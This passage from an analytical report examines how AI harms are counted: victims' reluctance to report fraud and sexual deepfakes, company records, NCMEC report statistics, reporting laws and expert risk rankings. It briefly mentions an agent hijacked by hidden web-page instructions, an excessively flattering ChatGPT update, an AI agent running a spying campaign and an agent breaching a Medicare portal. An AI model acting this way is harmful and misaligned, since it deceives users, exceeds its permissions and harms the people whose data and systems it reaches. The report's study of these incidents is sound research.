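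Some of this pessimism about reporting is justified. Only 19% of those who reported to federal authorities were satisfied with the outcome, compared with 34% of those who told a bank. The Associated Press and FRONTLINE interviewed 58 victims, and only one got any money back, through a settlement with her bank. But victims may be too pessimistic about banks. In PYMNTS's *53% of Scam Victims Recover Money When They Tell Their Bank*, only 12% of victims who told nobody recovered most or all of their money. Part of that gap may exist because people report the losses a bank is likely to refund. PYMNTS's *Scam Victims Stay Silent but Banks Pay the Price* reports that in another survey, more than a quarter of victims who hadn't told their bank didn't know they could.

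Fear of blame differs from shame because the victim worries about what others will do. One woman told Gallup that she feared criminal charges after scammers drew her into a fake job as a secret shopper. Other victims stay silent because they don't know they have been scammed. Surveys that ask victims why they stayed silent can't include them, although most of the people the FBI warned about cryptocurrency scams didn't know they had been scammed.

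### How surveys understate shame

Surveys are bad at detecting shame, because a person too ashamed to tell the police may not tell a pollster either. Suppose 100 victims report to nobody, 40 because they are ashamed and 60 because they see no point. Twenty of the ashamed victims deny to the pollster that anyone scammed them, so they are never asked why they didn't report. Ten of the remaining 20 ashamed victims say that reporting wouldn't have helped, which is easier to admit. Shame then accounts for 10 of the 80 answers, or 12.5%, when the true share is 40%.

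Nobody knows how large this effect is. FINRA Foundation's *Confident You Can Detect Fraud* (2026) reports that 14% of respondents were fraud victims, while respondents guessed on average that 46% of adults lose money to fraud each year. The Foundation attributes some of the gap to victims who didn't admit being defrauded in the survey, and some to media coverage that leads people to guess too high.

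In about four in ten of Gallup's cases, the victim was someone else in the respondent's household, so the respondent had to know why that person had kept quiet. Anyone who hid a scam from their family out of shame would be missing from these cases.

Shame and futility can also combine to keep victims silent. A victim who has lost $500 and sees a 5% chance of recovering it can expect to gain $25 by reporting. If she would give up $15 to avoid the effort and $20 to avoid the embarrassment, she won't report. She can truthfully say that reporting wasn't worth it, but she would have reported if she had felt no shame, or if the chance of recovery had been 10%. The 75% in Gallup's survey therefore doesn't show how many victims would come forward if reporting worked better.

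Privacy helps with some of these problems, since people should find it easier to admit they were fooled when there is no interviewer. Gallup collected its answers online and by post, promised confidentiality, and thinks this encouraged people to mention scams they hadn't reported. AP-NORC interviewed only 84 of its 1,133 respondents by phone. But respondents still have to trust the polling company, and privacy doesn't help people who can't admit to themselves what happened.

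Victims of ordinary fraud probably stay silent more because reporting seems futile, laborious or confusing than because they are ashamed. Evidence on where and when victims report supports this without relying on what they say about their motives. The claim is harder to support for sexual images, because reporting one may mean showing it to a stranger.

### How common sexual deepfakes and extortion are

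*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports the largest survey of adults. The polling company YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries, including the United States, Mexico, Poland and South Korea, in mid-2023. Of these, 8.0% said that since they turned 18, someone had created an image without their permission in which "their face and/or body were digitally altered" to show them in a nude or sexual way. And 14.5% said someone had threatened to post, send or show a nude or sexual image of them.

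The 8.0% includes images made with ordinary editing software. Umbach and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 1.2% of respondents said someone had made a sexual deepfake of them. Different wording and samples could explain much of the gap, so neither figure is a firm estimate of how many adults AI has harmed.

The widest survey of children is the one behind UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026). UNICEF, INTERPOL and the child-protection network ECPAT run the project, which surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries. They estimate from the results that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the previous year. In some of the countries, the share was 1 in 25.

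One in 25 is about 40 children in a sample of 1,000. If 1% of the children who were not victims answered yes by mistake, they would make up about ten of those 40. "At least" is therefore a little too strong, although some victims will have stayed silent and others won't know that a fake exists.

*Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by the American child-safety organisation Thorn, reports from a survey of 1,200 young people that 6% of teenagers had been victims of deepfake nudes and 10% knew a victim. An earlier Thorn survey found that 6% of minors had been victims of sexual extortion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More than 1 in 10 students say they know of peers who* (2024). Thorn defined this as a threat to reveal a sexual image unless the victim met a demand, such as paying money.

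Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 for *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*. They asked whether anyone had ever shared sexual images of the respondent online or by phone without permission, and 6.4% said yes. Of those, 26% said that at least one incident involved AI, which is about 1.7% of the whole sample, or some 30 people. The researchers counted "I don't know" as no, so the true share may be higher.

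| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | Adults, 10 countries | Digitally altered sexual image, since age 18 | 8.0% |
| Umbach and colleagues | Adults, 10 countries | Threat to share a sexual image, since age 18 | 14.5% |
| Thorn | US teenagers | Deepfake nude, ever | 6% |
| Los Angeles Times | US minors (Thorn survey) | Sexual extortion, ever | 6% |
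| UNICEF | Ages 12–17, 11 countries | Sexual deepfake, past year | Up to 4% |
| Cubitt and colleagues | Ages 16–18, Australia | Sexual image shared without consent, AI involved, before age 18 | About 1.7% |

The Australian figure is probably the lowest partly because it leaves out fakes that nobody shared. Even so, sexual deepfakes affect at least one or two in every hundred teenagers in these surveys, which makes them a common harm.

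### Whom these victims tell

Umbach and colleagues studied five kinds of image abuse. Of the adults who had experienced at least one, 30.9% had told nobody, 14.3% had told only friends, family or someone else informally, and 38.8% had reported it to the police, an online safety agency, a website or a search engine. The other 15.9% preferred not to say. If all of that last group had also told nobody, the share who told nobody would be about 47%.

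Among the Australian teenagers who had experienced non-consensual image sharing or sexual requests from an adult, 35.4% had told no other person. Of the 188 who had told anyone or anything, 18.7% had told a chatbot and 13.2% had told an authority (a teacher, a doctor, a helpline or the police). The group is small enough that this difference could be due to chance.

Formal reporting is rarest in UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), which combines surveys of about 21,000 children in 21 countries between 2020 and 2025. In 41% of cases of online sexual abuse the child told nobody, and in fewer than 1% the child contacted a helpline, a social worker or the police. Children who kept quiet most often said they didn't know where to go or whom to tell (25%), and embarrassment or shame came next (18%). Another 13% didn't think the incident was serious enough, and 7% worried about getting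 into trouble. One young woman in the Dominican Republic kept quiet because she thought her parents would take away her internet access.

Shame comes second here as well, but the figures probably understate its role in deepfakes and extortion. They cover all forms of online sexual abuse, and about three-quarters of the affected children had received unwanted sexual content, which is often less personal than a fake nude of the child. A child who says she doesn't know "who to tell" may also mean that she couldn't tell her parents, friends or teachers without embarrassment. An earlier study specifically about intimate images, cited by Umbach and colleagues, found that 43.9% of victims had told nobody. Their most common reason was embarrassment, followed by the feeling that talking wouldn't help.

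People also overestimate how willing they would be to speak up. In Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*, 62% of young people who had not been victims said they would tell a parent if it happened to them, but only 34% of victims had done so.

### What reaches the public record

*Whose Risks Count?* merges three incident databases, which contain 3,828 cases of deliberate misuse of all kinds since 2016, including fraud and political fakes. Even if every case were a sexual deepfake of a child, there would be only one record for about every 310 children in UNICEF's estimate for a single year. A record can cover several victims, such as a group of classmates, but that can't explain so large a gap. Complaint data don't close the gap either, since the FBI received 1,764 extortion complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, from people of all ages and about all kinds of threats.

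Victims' silence accounts for only part of the gap. About 79% of Gallup's fraud victims told at least one organisation, compared with 38.8% of adult victims of image abuse, so silence makes image abuse look about half as common relative to fraud. That is enough to change a ranking. If image abuse had 1,500 victims and fraud had 1,000, organisations would hear about roughly 580 cases of image abuse and 790 of fraud. But a factor of two can't explain a gap of several hundredfold. Most of the gap must come from cases that a platform, a school or the police know about but that never become news stories. Reporters have good reasons not to write about a fake nude of a child, and the victim's family may ask them not to.

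A harm can both embarrass and anger its victims, so anger alone doesn't determine whether they report it. Annoyance and anger were the most common feelings among the adult victims of image abuse, and many women also felt humiliated. A furious victim may still not want anyone else to see the picture, while a driver angry that their car brakes for no reason can complain without exposing anything private.

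### Differences by sex, age and country

In Cubitt and colleagues' study, about 1.9% of all boys and 1.5% of all girls experienced image sharing that involved AI, a difference too small to be reliable in a survey of this size. Cubitt and colleagues conclude that AI-enabled abuse disproportionately targets boys, but they base this on the share of image-sharing cases that involved AI, which was 37.5% among boys and 19.7% among girls. The gap is smaller across all boys and girls because girls experienced more image sharing overall.

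Boys and girls differ more in whom they tell. Of those who told anyone, 61% of girls and 34% of boys told a parent, while 45% of girls and 77% of boys told a friend. Parents are more likely than friends to call a school or the police, so official records probably miss more of the boys. UNICEF Innocenti adds that adults often minimise the abuse of boys, and that some perpetrators threaten to reveal a boy's sexual orientation or lie about it.

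Shame might also inflate the share of cases attributed to AI in surveys and complaints. A teenager who sent someone a real nude can avoid some of the blame by saying the picture is fake. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

Age also affects whether victims seek help, and its effect is changing. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 about how they respond to online sexual interactions, such as requests for nude photos. Since 2020, children aged 9 to 12 have become less likely to seek help in person, while teenagers have become more likely to. If this continues, counts based on what children tell adults will make the problem appear to shift towards teenagers, even if the true age pattern stays the same.

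Children told nobody about roughly a third of cases in eastern and southern Africa and nearly half in Latin America, a smaller difference than one might expect. If the true rates of abuse were equal, the African countries would have about 1.3 times as many cases that a child had told someone about. Formal reporting could differ much more between regions, but fewer than 1% of cases reached the police, a social worker or a helpline, so these surveys contain too few formal reports to compare.

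### When more reports are good news

Under-18s in the United Kingdom can report sexual images of themselves to Report Remove, a service that tries to get the images taken down. The service acted on 221 reports of suspected fakes in 2025 and 268 in the first half of 2026, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 2.4 times the 2025 total.

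This could mean that abuse is growing quickly, but a tiny rise in the share of victims who report it would have the same effect. The UK has roughly four million people aged 13 to 17. If 1% of them become victims of a sexual deepfake each year, that is 40,000 victims, and 221 reports would cover about 0.6% of them. At the 2026 pace, the share would be 1.3%, so one extra report for every hundred victims would more than account for the increase.

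More of them might report, however. Report Remove offers victims a result, and most fraud victims who stayed silent thought reporting wouldn't get them one. Publicity also helps. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* mentions that the IWF, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images, and the National Crime Agency warned parents that criminals can turn everyday photos into sexual images. A parent who has read such a warning is more likely to believe a child who says a picture is fake. A law that required platforms to remove these images on request could raise the number of reports even faster, and the first year's figures would then be a very poor measure of how much abuse there was.

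The British helpline Childline held over 2,400 counselling sessions about online child sexual abuse in a year, up 36%, according to NEN's *Childline counselling sessions about online child sexual abuse jump*. These figures are hard to interpret because one child can have several sessions, and some of the increase may come from children who would once have told nobody.

Repeating a survey can help show whether a rise in reports reflects more abuse or more disclosure. In Australia, 7.6% of respondents to a 2021 survey said that someone had shared sexual images of them without consent before they turned 18, compared with 6.4% in 2026. The samples differed slightly, but the results show no sign of a large increase. If reports to Australian authorities had doubled over those five years, greater willingness to speak would be a more likely explanation than more abuse. The comparison can't show whether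 AI-made images became more common, because only the 2026 survey asked about AI.

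## Records kept by companies and the incentives behind them

When a victim doesn't report a harm, the company that runs the chatbot, website or bank account involved may still have a record of it. Company records can also cover failed attempts and ordinary use, which complaints and surveys mostly miss. An analyst needs that information to calculate a rate of harm. But companies decide what to look for and, with few exceptions, what to publish.

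### What companies can see

The difference between what companies and outsiders know is greatest for AI agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need to explain why an agent caused harm, including the agent's activity logs, its developer's instructions, details of the tools it could use, and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

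Suppose an AI agent sends a customer's data to a stranger. Hidden instructions on a web page may have hijacked the agent, or it may have misunderstood an ordinary request. A journalist can report the leak, but usually only someone with the logs can tell which happened. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases rarely hold such information, because contributing is voluntary and much of the material is sensitive.

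Even the developer may not find the cause of a problem. After an April 2025 update made one of ChatGPT's models excessively flattering, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together caused it.

Developers rarely see what happens after a conversation ends. Anthropic can watch a user build malware with its model Claude and never learn whether anyone ran it.

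### Signs of suicidal planning on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is the figure behind the chatbot case study. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by December 2025, so that rate would be about 1.3 million people a week. OpenAI also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users and of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. These groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

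Only OpenAI could have produced this estimate, but it measures distress among users, not harm done by ChatGPT. It doesn't show how many of these people were already suicidal when they opened the app, whether they felt better or worse afterwards, or how many later hurt themselves. It also doesn't give a yearly total, which could range from 1.3 million, if the same people returned every week, to more than 60 million, if they were different people each week.

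The estimate also depends on how well OpenAI's software recognises these conversations. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of something so rare. Suppose 0.10% of users show these signs, and the software catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, nearly half of them wrongly. It would flag the same share if 0.18% of users showed the signs and there were hardly any false alarms. OpenAI didn't publish the two error rates with its estimate.

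OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in an announcement that its updated model produced 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations. A worrying number is easier to publish alongside an improvement, and no law required OpenAI to publish it again the next year. OpenAI also warned that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones because its definitions and tools change. The figure is therefore useful as a rough estimate for late 2025, but it is a weak baseline for measuring a trend.

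### Accounts banned for cyberattacks

Verizon mostly learns about breaches after a victim or investigator has discovered them. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* also uses a different kind of company record, Anthropic's data on 793 malicious actors who misused Claude between March 2025 and February 2026 and against whom Anthropic took action.

The researchers classified what these actors asked for using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The median actor sought help with about 15 techniques, and some with 40 or 50. According to TechTarget, less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. Attackers mostly used AI to do familiar things faster and on a larger scale.

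That is believable for most attackers, but the choice of catalogue favours this result. ATT&CK describes techniques that defenders already know, so a new combination of them will look like a set of old ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's own records. In a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, an AI agent carried out many stages of the attack by itself, deciding what to do next and what data to take. The campaign used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors did. The agent's ability to link them without human help was new, and ATT&CK had no entry for it.

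Guru and colleagues analysed a slightly larger set of 832 banned accounts, running to March 2026. About 69% of them used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, but only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. They gave each actor a risk score, and the share at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. They say better detection may have contributed to the rise.

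The sample had about one riskier account for every two low-risk ones in the first half of the year, and almost 1.3 for every low-risk one in the second half, so the ratio rose about 2.5 times. If the true mix of attackers had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become 2.5 times better at catching the riskier accounts, relative to the rest. That would be a big improvement in six months, so some of the rise is probably real. But the sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, and a change in which accounts met that condition could also have raised the share of riskier ones.

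Guru and colleagues also state that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. Their evidence is the rising share of riskier accounts, which can't establish this because a selected set of 832 bans doesn't show the total number of attackers.

The banned accounts also leave out attackers whom Anthropic didn't catch, those who used another company's models, and those who ran a downloaded model on their own computers. A ban doesn't show that anyone broke into anything. These records also become outdated quickly. National Law Review called the AI evidence in Verizon's report "already dated" because the report didn't mention Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software flaws almost as well as the most skilled human researchers.

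### A million reports from Amazon

American companies have a legal duty to report one kind of harm. When they become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material on their services, they must tell the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation that passes reports to the police. Its CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Five companies sent more than three-quarters of them, while only 170,193 came from the public, including about 5,700 from victims. The total therefore depends much more on how hard companies look for the material than on whether victims speak up.

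NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* puts the number of reports connected with generative AI at 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. For months, many people interpreted the 22-fold rise from 2024 to 2025 as a surge in AI-made abuse images.

AI-related reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) have been mistaken for reports of AI-generated images, beginning with the figures for the first half of 2025. That July, The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in those six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that NCMEC's form had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI", which companies ticked for different reasons. One company might have found an AI-made image, another a user's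 request for one, and a third a real photograph of abuse in data for training a model.

Amazon's reports came from scanning images and videos on the public web before using them to train its models. Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes that the Times corrected its story the next day, but only to say that the total included attempts to create such material. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. By then the press release for a Senate bill had cited the Times story as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

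Most of the reports didn't concern abuse material of any kind. Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, that it had filed 1,098,047 reports from this scanning in 2025. After people reviewed the files, Amazon judged 1,093,671 of the reports (99.6%) to be false alarms and withdrew them, which left 4,376.

NCMEC's breakdown for 2025 separates Amazon's reports from the rest.

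| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scan of training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Users who uploaded a file and typed prompts to try to generate it | 30,000+ |
| Users who applied AI to an abuse file without typing a prompt | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
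| AI's role unclear | 133,000+ |
| Total | 1.5 million |

Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, so its increase of about 1.07 million in 2025 accounts for roughly three-quarters of the overall rise. Without Amazon's 2025 reports, the total still rose about sixfold, from 67,000 in 2024 to more than 400,000 in 2025. That comparison doesn't remove Amazon's reports from the 2024 total. If the 67,000 included all of them, reports from everyone else rose about elevenfold, from about 36,000 to more than 400,000.

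### What the other 400,000 reports show

The remaining reports don't amount to 400,000 AI-generated images either. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* gives a later NCMEC figure of more than 200,000 reports with too little detail to determine how AI was involved. The table lists 133,000 such reports, and the difference would explain why its categories fall about 70,000 short of the total.

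NCMEC also counts 182,000 reports of people "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI abuse material. Only about 7,000 of these are in the category for people who had generated or possessed it. In a Google announcement, *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*, Brooks (2026) made the much stronger claim that all 182,000 were reports "involving AI-generated content".

Companies also overlook AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files labelled only about 11,000. In January 2026, Pfefferkorn wrote that reports of AI-generated material were "very low-volume". That was a reasonable response to the Amazon story, but the fuller figures NCMEC released in March are less reassuring.

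Reports are a poor guide to the number of victims too. NCMEC knows of just over 275 identified children directly harmed by AI-made abuse material in 2024 and 2025. UNICEF's survey implies that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries were the subjects of sexual deepfakes in a single year. The survey covers many more children, and it doesn't require anyone to find the image and identify the child in it.

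The figures for 2026 will be hard to compare with those for 2025 because several companies have changed their practices. Brooks reports that Google's new software labelled about 50,000 files as likely AI-generated in 30 days, more than four times as many as all companies had labelled in three years. About 11% of the 53,000 reports Google sent in that time contained at least one such file. At that pace, Google alone would send about 70,000 reports with an AI label in a year, more than NCMEC's AI-related total for 2024, even if nobody made more images than before.

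Amazon says it has greatly reduced its false alarms, which would lower the total. If its reports almost disappeared in 2026 while everyone else's doubled to 800,000, the national count would fall by nearly half.

Eight companies, including Amazon and Meta, sent 81% of all CyberTipline reports in 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. NCMEC has since told the committee that all eight have significantly improved their reporting after pressure from Senator Grassley.

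Growth in a single company's reports is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports for the first half of 2026, up from about 75,000 a year earlier. ChatGPT gained users over that year, and OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or file.

### Who gains from reporting and who from silence

Amazon had a good reason to report too much. It could break federal law by failing to report real abuse material, while a false report did it very little harm. The burden fell on NCMEC, which received more than a million reports it couldn't act on. An NCMEC official told Bloomberg that other companies scanning their training data had made only "a handful of reports", according to The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026). NCMEC's breakdown lists more than 12,000, but that is still only about one for every 90 from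 Amazon.

A company that suffers an attack has more reason to stay quiet. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They note that companies won't volunteer reports to a regulator if they expect to be fined, and that few systems try both to learn from failures and to punish them. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, mechanics and other staff.

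This is fair evidence that fear of penalties suppresses reports in general. Fear of losing customers probably does too, but the claim that either explains much of the gap in AI incidents is conjecture. Binance published an account of the theft it suffered within days, though a loss of $6.3 billion would have been very hard to hide.

Insurers learn about some of these losses through claims, but each keeps its data private. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* urges insurers to build a shared database. It argues that they would give up little by sharing, because AI changes so fast that private loss data soon stops being an advantage.

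Banks hear about much more fraud than the authorities do, as Gallup's survey showed. A common but unproven suspicion is that banks settle these cases privately to protect their reputation. A bank may also have no reason to ask whether AI was involved if the answer doesn't affect the refund.

AI developers have the most control over their own figures, because nobody else can check them. They can publish data that make their safeguards look effective, and companies that sell security products may gain from making a threat look large. In a letter to Grassley quoted by Capitol Releases, NCMEC complained that many technology companies "regularly tout" how many reports they submit without disclosing that millions lack basic information. Amazon was slow to disclose the false alarms in its reports. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned about them only a week before Bloomberg's story, after months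 of receiving the reports.

Delay can also keep a whole incident out of the record. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The same article reports that the government learned of the breach only in September. It therefore could not have included the breach in any count of AI incidents it made that July or August. The delay doesn't prove that OpenAI hid the breach, because it may have taken time to notice it and work out what the agent had done.

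Charities and police forces might gain from reporting large numbers, which they can use to ask for money. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) presented the 2025 figures under a fundraising banner. In autumn 2025, NCMEC had also described an "alarming increase" in AI-related reports without explaining what those reports contained.

There is no good evidence that NCMEC inflates its figures for money. Although Amazon has a seat on its board and gives it millions of dollars in computing credits, NCMEC said publicly in March 2026 that 1.1 million of the reports contained nothing it could act on. The idea that police forces exaggerate AI crime to get bigger budgets is also conjecture.

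### What the reporting laws cover

A legal duty can take some of these choices away from companies. Mengesha and colleagues describe four duties to report AI incidents in the European Union and the United States.

| Law | Who has to report | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and users of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents |
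| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control |

Because the authorities don't have to publish the reports, researchers may not be able to count the incidents even when companies comply.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that employers use to choose staff or lenders use to assess credit. A serious incident is broadly one that leads to death or serious damage to health, property or the environment, disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 73 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed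 postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for most of them and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The reporting duty has little effect until companies have to treat their systems as high-risk.

Lists of these laws depend on what their compilers count as incident reporting. Wei and Heim include China, where a 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government. Mengesha and colleagues leave China out, perhaps because illegal content isn't the same as a harmful event.

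These laws will add very little to counts of fraud or sexual abuse. Most of the chatbots, voice cloners and image generators that criminals use are not high-risk systems under the EU's rules, and a family's $20,000 loss to a voice-cloning scam is far too small to fall under the American laws.

A law aimed at a particular harm can greatly change how often that harm is reported. The REPORT Act of 2024 required online platforms to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children, as well as abuse images. Platforms sent the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) 8,480 reports of trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the rise to the law and thinks the later figure is closer to the true scale of the crime. A reader who didn't know about the law could mistake the twelvefold rise in reports for a twelvefold rise in trafficking.

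## How expert and industry threat rankings are made

Researchers base a threat ranking on how a group of people answer a question, not on recorded harms. The order of the risks therefore depends on who answers, how the question is worded, and how the researchers combine the answers.

### The Delphi study

The Delphi study of 272 experts, which Noetel and others at MIT and the University of Queensland published in June 2026, covers AI risks in the most detail. They emailed people from a database of researchers and practitioners, asked them to nominate colleagues, and let other people volunteer. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through nominations, 163 completed the survey. Panel members came from 37 countries, but 79% were in Europe or North America.

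Each expert selected the risks they knew about from the 24 and rated the severity of only those. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as now, then assuming that they make "pragmatic", cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The first round took place in September 2025. Before the later rounds, in October and November, the experts saw anonymous comments and charts of the group's answers. Of the experts, 214 answered in all three rounds.

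To get a severity score, the team numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and averaged them, weighting each level by its share of the points, as MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a page by the MIT group that led the study, explains. A risk with 10% of the points on negligible harm, 20% on minor, 40% on substantial, 20% on severe and 10% on catastrophic would score 3:

(0.1 × 1) + (0.2 × 2) + (0.4 × 3) + (0.2 × 4) + (0.1 × 5) = 3

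Five risks had the highest scores.

| Risk | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI able to deceive, design weapons and so on) | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads to unsafe releases) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
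| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, so the order within the top five means very little. Two risks outside the top five, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), also had an estimated chance of catastrophe above 10% even with pragmatic efforts. Environmental harm had the smallest group of specialists, with 34 people.

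Even with those efforts, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the 24 catastrophes were independent, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. But the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If all 24 estimates were for the same disaster, the combined chance could be as low as about 12%. Noetel didn't ask the panel for a combined figure and warns against inferring one.

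The averages also hide disagreement, which was greatest about the most extreme outcomes. Suppose three-quarters of a group give catastrophe no points, and the rest spread their points evenly over the five levels because they don't know which is most likely. The group's average is then 5%, although nobody in it thinks the chance is 5%.

The panel's ranking depended on the question. When Noetel asked all the experts to choose up to three risks that most concerned them, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation and large-scale disinformation. Overreliance on AI came 8th in this vote but 20th by severity.

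### What the severity scale includes

MIT FutureTech describes the top level of financial harm as an "economic collapse" costing $100 billion or more, but losses of that size can fall far short of a collapse. Spread over five years, $100 billion is $20 billion a year, slightly less than the online crime losses people reported to the FBI in 2025. An expert who attributes a large part of ordinary cybercrime to AI could therefore expect a "catastrophe" without expecting a collapse. An expert who counts only losses that would not have happened without AI might rate the same crime one or two levels lower.

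The team first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already do more damage than that in a year. This suggests they wanted experts to add up many small losses, but an expert who pictured the worst single event would have given ordinary fraud a much lower score.

The scale also sets an exchange rate between money and lives. A million deaths is on the same level as $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Two levels down, a single casualty is on the same level as $1 million. Noetel acknowledges that the kinds of harm at each level may not be equivalent, and any scale that covers deaths, money, privacy and democracy will have this problem.

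Some of the categories are too broad to compare with counts of harm. "Fraud & scams" includes investment fraud, blackmail, fake sexual images and plagiarism. "Weapons & cyberattacks" includes cheap malware and nuclear weapons. The study therefore can't show whether experts are more worried about deepfake scams or sexual deepfakes, or how much of their concern about weapons and cyberattacks is about hacking.

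### Weighing common harms against rare disasters

Suppose a fraud takes $5,000 from each of 100,000 victims a year, and a disaster that would cost $100 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year.

Fraud: 100,000 × $5,000 = $500 million a year

Disaster: 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion a year

The disaster has twice the expected cost of the fraud. But over ten years the fraud would produce a million cases, while the disaster would have a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of not happening. A perfect count would therefore put the fraud first, even though a perfect ranking by expected cost would put the disaster first.

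The second ranking depends entirely on the 1% yearly risk of disaster, which is the hardest number to check. At 0.5% the expected costs are equal, and at 0.1% the fraud costs five times as much as the disaster. Ten years without a disaster would hardly help anyone choose between these figures, because that outcome is 90% likely if the yearly risk is 1% and 99% likely if it is 0.1%.

Noetel's severity score would put the fraud well ahead of the disaster. Over five years, the fraud costs $2.5 billion, which is "severe" and scores 4. The disaster has about a 4.9% chance of happening in that time, so if it scores 5 when it happens and 1 when it doesn't, its average is only about 1.2. The score favours the fraud because each level adds one point, while losses grow roughly a hundredfold from one level to the next. Ranking by the chance of catastrophe reverses the order again, with 4.9% for the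 disaster and zero for the fraud.

Three reasonable ways of weighing the same facts therefore give different results, so readers need to know which one a ranking uses before comparing it with anything else.

### World leaders and security chiefs

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* uses an August and September 2025 survey of the Forum's own network of people in business, government, universities and other organisations. The Forum kept 1,302 of the 1,564 responses, excluding duplicates and those completed in less than two minutes. Respondents scored 33 preset risks for severity and chose the one they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026.

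"Geoeconomic confrontation", in which countries use trade, sanctions and investment rules as weapons, ranked first for 2026 and over two years. Extreme weather ranked first over ten years. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 8th for 2026, 30th over two years and 5th over ten.

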